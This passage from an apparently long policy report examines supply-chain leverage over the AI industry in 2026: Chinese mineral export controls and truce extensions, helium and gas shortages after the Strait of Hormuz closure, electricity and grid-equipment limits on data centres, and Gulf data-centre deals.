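MakhanaMornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) sets out the six October notices and their window, which AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) confirms. The commerce ministry's notice of 23 November 2026 dates the extension for the American near-ban from 28 November to 27 January. The Straits Times wrote that this extension aligned the ban with the parts of the truce that expire on 10 January, but the extension ends 17 days later than that. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) gives the date for the Affiliates Rule.

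China's tariff notice of 9 November also extends the suspension of a 24% tariff on American goods by two months and keeps a 10% tariff. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) lists further pauses on port fees and measures against American companies.

If the truce collapsed on 10 January, the October controls would return first. The 0.1% test would presumably apply at once, because its starting date has already passed. During the pause, exports of gallium and germanium still need the ordinary licences that China introduced in 2023, and American arms makers still can't legally buy either metal from China.

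### China's answer to the November 2026 chip rule

The US rule on rented computing tested the truce. Washington announced it on 16 November, a week after the first extensions and 11 days before the pause on the American near-ban was due to end. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures should the United States "insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", Xinhua reported.

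Beijing announced the extension on 24 November, several days before the pause was due to expire. It could have retaliated by letting it lapse. The Straits Times quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, as saying that China was showing patience while different US agencies worked out what they wanted. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce and retained "a re-escalation switch". Xi also had domestic reasons to stay calm, as a party leadership congress was due in 2027.

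China's restraint doesn't show that its threat has weakened. The rule gave existing data centres until February to obtain licences, so Beijing had little damage to respond to yet, and restricting mineral exports in November would have left it with less to bargain with in January. The threat didn't deter Washington from issuing the rule, but it may still affect how strictly BIS applies the rule. Outsiders can judge that only from the licences BIS grants.

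### How long replacement would take

The estimates below are based on project schedules and cover only essential uses in the United States and allied countries. Replacing all Chinese supply would take longer. Mining and refining projects often run late, so the upper figures are safer for planning.

| Material | Projects under way | Years from late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Alcoa and Japanese partners in Western Australia, 100 tonnes a year; Atalco in Louisiana, up to 50 tonnes | 1–3 |
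| Germanium | Umicore of Belgium, with material from Congo; Korea Zinc in South Korea and Tennessee | 2–4 |
| Antimony | Perpetua's Stibnite mine in Idaho; US Antimony's smelters in Montana and Mexico | 2–4 |
| Battery graphite | Syrah in Louisiana and Novonix in Tennessee | 3–6 |
| Dysprosium, terbium | Lynas in Malaysia; MP Materials in California; Iluka in Australia | 3–5 |
| Yttrium | Small lines at rare earth refineries | 3–6 |

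Gallium should be the quickest to replace because the quantities are tiny. The United States uses about 20 tonnes of it a year, though it also imports gallium inside wafers and finished chips. The Australian plant alone could supply several times that amount. Its partners originally aimed to start production by the end of 2026.

The antimony mine in Idaho should open around 2028 and meet about a third of American demand in its early years. New graphite supply takes longer because battery makers test a new supplier's material for years, and producers of synthetic graphite have to heat it to about 3,000°C, which uses a lot of electricity.

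Making heavy rare earth magnets outside China requires several new steps in a row. Lynas produced its first separated dysprosium oxide in Malaysia in May 2025, and terbium a month later, the first commercial output outside China in many years. Someone then has to turn the oxide into metal, and the metal into magnets. MP Materials, which now owns Mountain Pass, plans to raise its magnet capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year from 2028. China makes well over 200,000 tonnes a year, so plants of this size can supply defence and chipmaking equipment but not the world's cars.

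### Stockpiles and price guarantees

A stockpile can cover the years before new plants open. At $1,000 a kilogram, three years of American gallium use would cost about $60 million, roughly a third of the price of one EUV machine. The government should have bought this stockpile before provoking a cut-off, but it can still do so during the pause. In February 2026 Washington announced Project Vault, a stockpile of critical minerals funded by about $12 billion in loans and private money.

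The form of a stockpile matters as much as its size. Dysprosium oxide is no use to a maker of chipmaking equipment if nobody outside China can turn it into the right magnet. Finished magnets, spare motors and coated chamber parts are more useful to store, even though they cost more and may become obsolete. China can also limit stockpiling through its export licences, and in 2025 it warned foreign companies against hoarding rare earths.

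China can also undercut new refineries by lowering prices after they open. To protect MP Materials from this, the Pentagon agreed in 2025 to guarantee the company $110 a kilogram for ten years for neodymium-praseodymium, the main magnet ingredient, and bought $400 million of its shares. If the market price is $60, the government pays the other $50, or $50 million for every 1,000 tonnes. Such a guarantee might have saved Molycorp. But taxpayers pay most when Chinese supply is cheap and the danger of retaliation seems remote, which is when a later government will be most tempted to stop paying.

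### Whether the threat weakens with use

Many analysts expect each Chinese embargo to be less effective than the last, because buyers respond by finding other suppliers. Japan's experience partly supports this view. Japan bought about 90% of its rare earths from China in 2010 and about 60% in recent years, and the company it rescued became the first to challenge China in heavy rare earths.

But that took 15 years, and in 2025 China's controls caused more disruption than they had in 2010. Most countries stopped paying for alternatives when prices fell. Beijing also chose its targets better the second time, restricting the heavy rare earths that Lynas did not yet separate. China's rules on refining equipment and know-how could also slow new competitors.

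Governments have responded far more forcefully since 2025 than they did after 2010, buying shares, setting price floors and building stockpiles as well as making loans. If they keep funding these measures, China's control over gallium and antimony supplies should weaken before 2030. Its control over heavy rare earths and yttrium will probably last longer. A US government that plans a severe chip control before about 2029 should expect China to be able to stop some factories in response.

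The short extensions of the truce let Chinese material flow, which lowers prices and makes new refineries less attractive, but they also leave buyers unsure whether they will have a supplier in two months. MNI warned in 2025 that repeated renewals could make companies reluctant to sign long-term contracts. This uncertainty gives carmakers a reason to pay more for magnets from Malaysia or California, and a permanent settlement would remove that reason.

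## Fuel and helium imports for the countries that make chips

Taiwan, South Korea and Japan make most of the world's advanced chips and memory, but they produce almost no oil or gas, so ships bring in the fuel for their power stations and the helium their chip factories use for cooling. Before 2026, much of that fuel and helium came from the Persian Gulf through the Strait of Hormuz. The war between Iran, the United States and Israel then closed that route for months, which tested whether losing a large supplier would stop advanced chip production.

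### Imported gas in the power supply

Taiwan imports about 96% of its energy, according to Energy Connects' *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026). Gas provided 43% of its electricity in 2024, according to the US government's EIA (2026). CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan’s Unique Energy Security Challenge* puts the share at 48% in 2025, the year the island's last nuclear reactor closed. TSMC uses 9% of Taiwan's electricity, and its share may reach 15% around 2030.

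Taiwan imports liquefied natural gas (LNG), which exporters cool to about −162°C to shrink it for shipping. Some of the liquid constantly boils off and raises the pressure in the tank, so the Global Taiwan Institute (2025) considers an adequate stockpile almost impossible with current technology. Taiwan keeps 11 or 12 days' worth of LNG, but about 40 days of coal and at least 90 days of crude oil. It plans to raise the gas reserve to 14 days in 2027.

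Taiwan was further from a blackout than these figures suggest. Qatar supplied about a third of its gas in 2025, so an 11-day reserve would cover the loss of Qatari gas for about 33 days, roughly the time a tanker takes to arrive from the US Gulf Coast. Even without replacement gas, Taiwan would have lost about 16% of its electricity, and the government could have kept TSMC's factories running by cutting off other users. A Chinese blockade would be much harder to withstand because it could stop coal, oil and the rest of the gas too.

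Before the war, Japan bought 90% of its crude oil but only about 11% of its LNG from the Middle East, according to *The Strait of Hormuz crisis threatened Asia's oil and gas lifeline* (Silver, 2026). The LNG figure matters more to chip factories because Japan burns little oil to make electricity. South Korea gets roughly 30% of its electricity from nuclear reactors, which run for more than a year between refuellings. Taiwan was therefore the most vulnerable of the three countries to a loss of gas.

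### What helium does in a chip factory

Chip factories use helium to cool wafers during etching. Etching machines remove material with plasma, which heats the wafer, and the features come out differently if the temperature varies. A factory may etch the same wafer hundreds of times. The wafer sits in a near-vacuum that carries away hardly any heat, so the machine blows helium across its back. Helium conducts heat about six times as well as nitrogen. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says helium makes cooling faster and more consistent. Factories also use helium to carry chemicals during deposition and to cool EUV machines.

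Nitrogen or argon would cool the wafers more slowly, so the factory would finish fewer per hour. Even switching helium suppliers can take months of testing, because the gas must be at least 99.999% pure. A consultant in Scientific American's *The AI boom is dangerously dependent on helium* puts helium at less than 1% of the cost of a processed wafer. A chipmaker would therefore much rather pay double for helium than slow a factory that cost billions of dollars.

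Helium forms underground as uranium and thorium decay, and some of it collects in natural gas fields. An LNG plant cools the gas until the methane turns liquid. The helium stays gaseous and becomes concentrated in the remaining gas, so the plant can recover it even if the original gas contained very little. Two of Qatar's three helium plants work this way. If tankers can't leave, the LNG tanks fill up, the plant shuts down and helium production stops. As with gallium, a higher price barely raises output, because producers don't liquefy more natural gas just to sell the helium.

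The production figures below come from the US Geological Survey (Goodin (2026), in *Helium and Rare Gases*).

| Country | Helium output in 2025 (million cubic metres) | Share of world output | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 81 | 43% | More exports to Asia |
| Qatar | 63 | 33% | Production stopped in March |
| Russia | 18 | 9% | Temporary export controls from April |
| Algeria | 11 | 6% | – |
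| Canada | 6 | 3% | – |
| China | 3 | 2% | Temporary export ban from July |

### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The war began on 28 February 2026, and Iran declared the strait closed within days. Iranian drones and missiles struck Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas complex, on 2 and 18 March. CBS News' *It's not just oil* reported at the end of March that Qatar had stopped producing helium. Repairs to equipment that produced about 14% of Qatar's helium could take three to five years.

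A ceasefire in April did not reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Iran lifted its blockade in mid-June but announced a new closure on 20 June (Asian Oil and Gas, *Qatari LNG Carriers Re-Enter Hormuz as Traffic Through Strait Slumps*, 2026). On 7 July an attack hit a Qatari LNG tanker, and the next Qatari shipment did not get through until the end of the month (The National, *Qatar sends first LNG shipment through Strait of Hormuz since tanker attack*, 2026). Ship trackers saw no Qatari LNG pass in August, though some tankers may have sailed with their transponders off. Traffic picked up in September, and by early November tankers were loading at about half the pre-war rate (gCaptain, *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels*, 2026).

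The spot price of helium more than doubled early in the war, but buyers with long-term contracts faced a smaller increase. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, raised its helium prices by an average of just over 30% from July (DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026)). European gas still cost more than twice its pre-war price in November.

Taiwan bought replacement gas and avoided power shortages. A critic of its energy policy told the Taipei Times (2026) that each LNG cargo cost about NT$1 billion ($32 million) more than before. The government accepted $620 million in extra spending on spot cargoes, which would cover that increase for about 20 cargoes, close to the 22 or so that Qatar would normally have sent in two months. In May the economics ministry said there had been no electricity shortages since the war began and that Taiwan had enough gas through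 September.

### Whether chip output fell

Taiwan's chipmakers entered the war more exposed to a helium shortage than any other major buyer. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* that they bought nearly 88% of their imports of helium and similar gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. Based on Qatar's share alone, one would have expected TSMC to cut production within months.

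No major chipmaker has reported doing so. Ten weeks into the war, TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* found no reported problems at Intel, UMC, GlobalFoundries or Tower. In June, TSMC said it expected no significant effect, and Infineon and STMicroelectronics said production had continued as normal (Petroni and Orru, in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*). At the end of July, *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) reported no broad disruption in Taiwan, South Korea or Japan.

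Companies have reasons to reassure their customers, but sales data support their assurances. TrendForce put foundry revenue at almost $53.5 billion in the second quarter, the war's first full quarter, up more than 25% from a year earlier. Higher prices may explain part of that increase, but TSMC earns most of that revenue and could not have hidden a long stoppage.

Evidence from the autumn is thinner. A chemistry professor told Marketplace on 6 November that she had heard of no plant closures (*Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026). Polar Semiconductor, a small manufacturer in Minnesota, said one of its three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries. Helium shortages therefore probably didn't reduce advanced chip output, though some smaller factories may have produced less than they wanted to.

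### Stocks, rationing and recycling

Chipmakers use about a quarter of the world's helium, or some 48 million cubic metres a year. An analyst at Moody's told Petroni and Orru that underground caverns hold more than that amount. If the caverns held exactly 48 million cubic metres, the stock formula would give very different results depending on who used the helium.

| Assumption | Yearly shortfall (million cubic metres) | How long the stock lasts |
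|---|---|---|
| All users draw on it to replace Qatar's output | 63 | 9 months |
| Spare supply equal to 15% of the market fills part of the gap | 35 | 17 months |
| The same, and nobody gets helium for balloons or airships | 2 | Over 20 years |
| Only chipmakers draw on it, after losing a third of their supply | 16 | 3 years |

The 15% surplus is a consultant's estimate from the start of the war. The third row assumes that the world uses the same share of its helium as lifting gas as the United States does, 17%. During a shortage, suppliers can ration helium in roughly this way, giving hospitals and chipmakers priority over party balloons. Chipmakers can also outbid most other users. Helium is very hard to replace inside a chip factory, but users elsewhere in the economy can save a lot of it.

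Helium stored in a Texas cavern could not reach factories in Taiwan immediately. Helium travels in about 2,000 special containers, and the closure trapped many of them in Qatar or delayed them at sea, so factories first had to rely on their own stocks. Trivium China's *Beyond export controls* estimated that leading chipmakers outside mainland China could last up to six months on storage, contracts and recycling combined. If a Taiwanese factory had a full six months of helium on site and lost 88% of its supply, it would have run out in late September. Factories that were still running normally in November must have found new supplies.

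Recycling can make a helium stock last much longer. A factory with 60 days of helium in stock that lost 88% of its supply would last 68 days, or almost 160 if it could recapture half of the helium it used. Samsung already has a recycling system and is expanding its use, so a consultant's statement to Scientific American that chipmakers don't recycle helium is too broad.

### What forecasters expected

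The consultants in Scientific American were close to right in the first weeks of the war. They expected a shortage, but thought suppliers would redirect helium to chipmakers. BISI's *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility* predicted more damage, with chipmakers forced within 90 days to put AI servers first and delay chips for consumer electronics. Consumer electronics companies did struggle to get memory in 2026, but AI demand had caused that shortage before the war.

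S&P Global's *Helium supply risk re-emerges as a strategic threat to advanced semiconductor manufacturing* warned of a lasting constraint if the disruption continued into the second half of the year. The disruption did continue, but without any known loss of advanced production. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, warned in June that helium could hold back AI chips (Zafar, 2026, *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*). Memory and packaging remained tighter limits than helium.

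The more pessimistic forecasters were right that chip factories can't do without helium, but they underestimated how much other users and suppliers could adjust. German managers who feared the loss of Russian gas in 2022 made the same mistake. The war didn't test a complete cut-off, however, because about two-thirds of the world's helium production was outside Qatar and the largest producer wanted the chip factories to keep running.

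### The United States as supplier to its own suppliers

By July, the United States was the largest supplier of helium and similar gases to each of Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). About two months into the war, Taiwan was also buying roughly 60% of its crude oil from the United States, whereas in 2024 it had bought almost 70% from the Middle East. It plans to raise the American share of its LNG from about 10% in 2025 to 25% by 2029.

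Relying on American helium and fuel weakens the supplier countries' position if they ever want to restrain the United States. A Taiwanese or South Korean government that threatened to withhold chips already risked losing American design software and machines. It now also risks losing helium and, in Taiwan's case, a growing share of its fuel. To protect itself from another closure of the Strait of Hormuz, Taiwan became more dependent on the United States, which buys many of its best chips.

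Washington would also hurt itself by using this power. Cutting off TSMC's helium would stop production of Nvidia's accelerators, so the threat is hard to believe while American companies rely on Taiwanese factories. The threat would become more believable if advanced production moved to the United States, where Intel and Micron already use mostly American helium. The Moody's analyst said the United States has a "huge interest" in stable chip supplies, which is why Asian factories could count on its help in 2026.

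American supply is also limited. The United States exported only 38 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, against Qatar's output of 63 million, and the government sold its last helium reserve in 2024. On 23 October 2026 the US Energy Department listed helium as a critical material, which gives producers more access to federal finance and increases government monitoring (St. John (2026), in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). A department official called helium a possible "single point of failure". The listing does not restrict exports, but it should help the government learn where the gas goes.

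In October, even QatarEnergy signed two contracts to buy up to 7 million tonnes of LNG a year in total from US plants, so that it would have gas to sell if the Strait of Hormuz closed again (MarineLink's *QatarEnergy Purchases Long-Term LNG Supplies In Case of Future Hormuz Disruptions* (2026)). Deliveries under the larger contract should start in 2031.

Iran showed that a country with no chip industry can cut off a third of the world's helium supply. But Iran couldn't choose who went without, and the shortage fell more heavily on users who couldn't pay as much as chipmakers. China tried to exploit Taiwan's difficulties by offering it secure energy if it gave up its sovereignty, but Taiwan bought fuel elsewhere.

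### China's exposure

China's chip factories kept smaller helium stocks than Taiwan's, so China looked more vulnerable to the shortage in that respect. Trivium China estimated that the country imported well over 85% of its helium, more than half of that from Qatar, and had no state reserve. In China, the price of the purest grade rose 110% in the first weeks of the war. Trivium warned that some mainland factories, especially smaller ones making older chips, could run out within weeks.

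SMIC earned 5.4% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter, so its factories evidently did not stand idle that spring. Smaller Chinese companies may have had trouble without anyone reporting it.

Beijing moved to create a helium reserve in June and temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July. Hsiao (2026, *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*) read the ban as a sign that Beijing expected the disruption to last, and thought the ban could tighten the world market. Its effect on the market was probably small, since China produces only 2% of the world's helium. The ban made more sense as a way to keep scarce gas at home than as retaliation. China was still importing heavily in August (Li 2026, *China reshapes helium supply chain as semiconductor demand rises, import risks persist*).

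Russia is the obvious alternative to Qatar for China. It supplied 40% of China's helium imports in 2025, and American and European sanctions leave it with few other large customers. If China's output of 3 million cubic metres covers at most 15% of its needs, China has to import at least 17 million. Russia produces about 18 million but needs some of that itself, and in April it restricted exports to supply its own users first.

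China's fuel imports are large but matter less to its AI industry. Before the war, about a fifth of the world's oil trade passed through Hormuz. Over 80% of that oil went to Asia, and China was one of the main buyers. China imports roughly 70% of its oil and 40% of its gas, but gas generates only about 3% of its electricity, while coal, most of it mined in China, generates more than half. Losing Gulf oil and gas would hurt Chinese drivers, households and chemical companies long before it shut down a chip factory or data centre.

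The United States is a net exporter of oil and gas, so a foreign fuel embargo would have little direct effect on its electricity supply. Its AI industry is exposed to fuel shortages mainly through the Asian factories that make its chips and memory. Huawei now relies much more on factories in mainland China, so a fuel shortage in Taiwan would reduce America's supply of accelerators more than China's.

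## Electricity for data centres and the trade in power equipment

Accelerators need power and cooling, and a large site may wait longer for electricity than for chips. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power.

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025 and may use 950 TWh in 2030, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA). The higher figure would be only about 3% of world demand, so the shortage of electricity is mostly local. Marciniak points out that a country can have plenty of electricity while one region lacks the lines and substations to deliver it.

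### What one gigawatt can run

Nvidia sells its Blackwell Ultra accelerators in racks of 72 that draw about 140 kilowatts (kW). That comes to 1.94 kW per accelerator, including its share of the other processors and network switches in the rack. If cooling and power conversion add 20%, a one-gigawatt (GW) site can run

1,000,000 kW / (1.94 kW × 1.2) ≈ 430,000 accelerators

These would equal about 1.1 million H100s, more than a third of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates all Chinese companies can use. The site could run only about 650,000 actual H100s, which need about 1.5 kW each with cooling. An owner short of electricity can therefore gain computing power by replacing old chips.

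Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026. If each used as much power as a Blackwell Ultra, together they would need almost 14 GW. If the United States received 72% of them, matching its share of the world's AI computing power, it would need about 10 GW of additional power. The US government expects the country's total electricity use to grow by 53 TWh in 2026, equal to 6 GW running all year, and by 131 TWh, or 15 GW, in 2027, according to Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus*. Some of the new chips will replace older ones and few will run at full power all year, but the electricity supply is clearly tight.

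### American and Chinese electricity

China used about two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2025 and added about ten times as much generating capacity. The table's 2026 growth forecasts come from the US government and from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. The data-centre figures are IEA estimates from 2025.

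| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use in 2025 | 4,195 TWh | About 10,400 TWh |
| Expected growth in 2026 | 53–84 TWh (1.3–2%) | About 570 TWh (5.5%) |
| Generating capacity added in 2025 | 53 GW | About 540 GW |
| Data-centre use in 2024 | About 180 TWh | About 100 TWh |
| Projected rise in data-centre use by 2030 | 240 TWh | 175 TWh |

The capacity figures exaggerate the difference, because about four-fifths of China's new capacity was wind and solar, which produce far less over a year than their maximum. Growth in electricity use is a fairer comparison. China's expected increase for 2026 alone is more than all the world's data centres used in 2025.

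Data centres also strain the American power system more than China's. They caused about half of the growth in US electricity use in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. In China, factories and electric cars account for much of the growth, and data centres add little.

### Whether plentiful power can make up for weaker chips

Chinese power is plentiful, but it isn't especially cheap. Axios' *Data centers dominate rising U.S. power demand growth* (2026) cites an IEA finding that energy-intensive industries in the European Union paid more than twice as much for electricity in 2025 as those in the United States, and nearly 50% more than those in China. Chinese industries therefore paid at least a third more than American ones.

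Huawei's chips also need more power for the same work. By SemiAnalysis's figures, Huawei's system of 384 chips draws 559 kW and performs 300 petaflops at 16 bits, or 0.54 petaflops per kilowatt. Nvidia's rack performs 180 petaflops on 140 kW, or 1.29. To match a one-gigawatt Nvidia site, a Chinese operator would need

1 GW × 1.29 / 0.54 ≈ 2.4 GW

The extra 1.4 GW would use about 12 TWh a year, or 2% of one year's growth in Chinese demand. Electricity would cost the American site $0.7 billion a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the Chinese site $2.2 billion at 10.7 cents. The $1.5 billion difference is large but affordable, since 430,000 Nvidia accelerators at roughly $50,000 each would cost over $21 billion. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that some Chinese provinces had cut power bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips. A cut of half would remove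 most of the difference.

China can therefore make up for inefficient chips with electricity, but only if it has the chips. If all 1.5 million accelerators that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026 drew as much power as those in the 384-chip system, they would need about 2.6 GW, including cooling. China adds that much supply in a couple of weeks. More power plants would not help Huawei get more memory or better yields.

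### The equipment that limits US growth

The United States imported $77.1 billion worth of transformers, switchgear and lithium-ion batteries in 2025, up from $33.2 billion in 2020, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, which argues for more domestic manufacturing.

| Input | Main suppliers to the US | Waiting time | Share from China or Russia | Controls |
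|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | South Korea, Mexico, Canada, Europe | 2–4 years | China: 3% of transformer imports by value | US order of August 2026 |
| Gas turbines | GE Vernova (US), Siemens Energy (Germany), Mitsubishi Heavy (Japan) | 3–5 years | Very little | US order of August 2026 |
| Lithium-ion batteries | China, South Korea, Japan | Months | China: 50% of imports by value | US tariffs and August order; Chinese licensing, suspended |
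| Solar panels and inverters | South-East Asia, India, US factories | Months | China: over 80% of world panel-making capacity | US tariffs and limits on foreign inverters |
| Enriched uranium | Urenco (Britain, Germany, Netherlands), Orano (France), Rosatom (Russia) | Years for new plants | Russia: 26% of enrichment purchases | US ban with waivers; Russian export licensing |

The August 2026 order *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* lets the energy secretary block US buyers from purchasing grid equipment from companies under the control or jurisdiction of certain governments. It covers 24 countries, chiefly China, but bars no purchase until the Energy Department finds that particular equipment poses an unacceptable risk, as Bonner (2026) explains in *Trump bulk power equipment ban sparks industry pushback*. The department has until 24 December to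 publish its rules.

Large transformers step the grid's high voltage down to a level a data centre can use. A one-gigawatt site needs at least ten 100-megavolt-ampere units, plus spares. pv magazine (2026) reports waits of up to four years for high-capacity units. According to CWIEME Berlin, an industry trade fair, Asian factories deliver in about 12 months on average, while European factories take 48 to 60 months and supply about 40% of US imports of large transformers.

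Losing Chinese transformers would add little to the overall US shortage, but it would delay some data centres. China supplies 3% of US transformer imports, according to Rystad Energy's *US executive order targets Chinese grid hardware* (2026). Wood Mackenzie's *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment* estimates that the US market is already 15% short of power transformers. If imports provide 80% of supply, losing the Chinese share would raise the shortage to about 17%. Much of that loss would fall on data centres, which Wood Mackenzie finds have been buying Chinese units of 100 MVA and above to shorten their wait. Korean and other suppliers could eventually replace those units. The shortage is also easing, from an earlier Wood Mackenzie estimate of 30% in *Transformer troubles*.

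Three companies make more than 70% of the world's gas turbines, according to Energy Central's *AI-Driven Demand for Gas Turbines Risks a New Energy Crunch*. EUCI reports that Siemens Energy says its waiting time is about three years. A Mitsubishi Power executive told S&P Global that delivery times across the industry had reached five years (*Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*, 2026). GE Vernova is taking reservations for 2031, according to Martucci's *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026).

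A new gas plant costs nearly $2,800 per kilowatt, three times as much as in 2021. The IEA finds that a data centre with its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% more capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in load. A plant for a one-gigawatt site would therefore cost $3.6 billion to $4.8 billion, about a fifth of the price of the accelerators. AI companies can afford that, but they can't buy a turbine for delivery next month unless another buyer gives up its place in the queue.

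Germany and Japan could lengthen the wait for turbines by withholding their own, but they could not stop GE Vernova from making them at its factories in the United States. China could best disrupt this market by restricting exports of yttrium, which protects turbine blades from heat.

Batteries give China more leverage than transformers or turbines do. The IEA reports that AI data centres' power demand repeatedly swings by more than half of their capacity within a second, and batteries smooth these swings. China supplies 50% of US lithium-ion battery imports, South Korea 15% and Japan 13%. Rystad Energy thinks neither South Korea nor Japan could replace the Chinese volume.

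American buyers have shifted away from China faster for complete storage systems. *Power Surge* (2025), a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, found that China supplied over half of US imports of these systems. In the first half of 2026, China was only the third-largest supplier, according to the Atlantic Council, which warns that systems from allied countries often contain Chinese parts. If the Energy Department's rules also cover Korean or Mexican factories with Chinese owners or components, the rules could create the shortage that US officials fear.

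Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reports that China's suspended October 2025 controls also cover lithium battery technology. A full cut-off would harm electric cars and grid storage more than AI. The IEA expects the world's data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030. If each battery could run for four hours, their total capacity would be at most 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or about 20 GWh added a year. The world makes well over 1,000 GWh of batteries a year, so even if China makes 80% of them, other countries make at least 200 GWh. Data centres could outbid carmakers for the tenth of that they would need, at least until factories outside China ran short of Chinese graphite.

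China dominates solar manufacturing, but a cut-off in Chinese supply would affect only new projects, because installed panels keep producing for decades. The United States also limits this trade. *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*, from projectfinance.law, lists a ban on foreign inverters, which convert a panel's current for the grid, and minimum import prices for polysilicon products. It also reports that the administration is considering a ban on Chinese equipment inside data centres. Losing Chinese solar parts would raise costs and push developers towards gas, which is slower to build while turbines are scarce.

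The August order also warns that foreign equipment might contain digital back doors. These could let a supplier interfere with equipment it had already delivered, which it could not do through an embargo. The evidence for back doors is weak so far. *US grid equipment ban a 'political show,' contradicts real industrial needs* (Chi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reports, citing Reuters, that the US Energy Department examined about 30 Chinese inverters and found no evidence of malicious communication equipment. A later software update could change how an inverter behaves, so a clean test does not rule out future interference.

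Russia provided almost 26% of the uranium enrichment that US reactor operators bought in 2025, up from 17% a decade earlier, according to nuclear-news' *Kremlin Still Key for US Atomic Power Despite Looming Import Ban* (2026). Nuclear plants generate about a fifth of American electricity, so Russian enrichment supports roughly 5% of the total. Congress banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in 2024 but allowed waivers until the end of 2027, and Russia began requiring export licences in November 2024.

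A sudden halt in Russian supplies of enriched uranium would take a long time to affect the US power supply. Reactors usually run for 18 to 24 months between refuellings, and each refuelling replaces only about a third of the fuel. European enrichers and their plant in New Mexico could cover part of the gap, at a higher price. Russia could make American nuclear power more expensive and perhaps force some reactors to close for a time, but 95% of US electricity does not depend on Russian enrichment.

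### Opposition in American towns

American voters can also stop a data centre, even if it can import the equipment it needs. On 3 November 2026 they voted against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents complain of higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

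Developers cannot easily avoid voters by building in remote places. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, reports that American companies are building 21 large AI data centres, 19 of them within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. A developer that loses a vote can move to another county, so local bans reduce national construction by less than the number of cancelled projects suggests. But the developer may need new land, permits and a grid connection.

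Many developers plan to avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own gas plants. Kauf counts 47 GW of such projects for US data centres, but the IEA's satellite tracking shows that only about a fifth have started clearing land or building. These plants need the same scarce turbines, and their exhaust can provoke more opposition.

### The Gulf states' offer

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have gas, sunshine, money and governments that can approve a site without a local vote, but they lack chips. In May 2025 President Trump and the Emirati president announced a 5 GW data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 was to build the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Under a preliminary agreement reported by Reuters, the Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for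 American companies. At 2.33 kW per chip, a year's allowance would need about 1.2 GW, so filling the campus would take more than four years.

In return, the Emirates agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home, and to tighten their rules against passing chips to others. G42 had already agreed to remove Huawei equipment to secure a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024. Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, announced chip purchases from Nvidia and AMD and plans for about 6 GW of data centre capacity by 2034.

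The US government approved far fewer chips at first. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell Ultra chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. That many chips would use about 82 megawatts, less than half the 200-megawatt capacity of Stargate UAE's first phase, which was due to open in 2026. American cloud companies applied separately for licences for their own data centres in the region.

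The first phase was still under construction when the war with Iran began in February 2026. Within days, Amazon said drones had struck two of its data centres in the Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, and advised customers to move their work to other regions. The IEA now lists attacks on data centres among the risks to energy security. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz threatened these sites less directly, because the Gulf states burn their own gas, although the Emirates also import some from Qatar by pipeline.

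The strikes weakened the case for putting a large share of America's computing power in the Gulf. Air defences and backup sites add to the cost. A company that keeps enough spare capacity in America to replace a lost Gulf campus also saves little American electricity by building the Gulf campus. The Gulf states could still cause delays by withdrawing land, power or investment, but they would lose access to American chips, and Washington controls the licences for every new shipment.

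## Whether supplier countries can restrain the leading country

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Germany control steps in chipmaking that neither the United States nor China can yet replace. They have used this control mainly against China, mostly because Washington pressed them to. Several researchers now propose using it against the United States, or against whichever country leads in AI. Many of them use the looser term "middle powers", which also includes countries such as Britain and France.

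### Chips in exchange for access to AI

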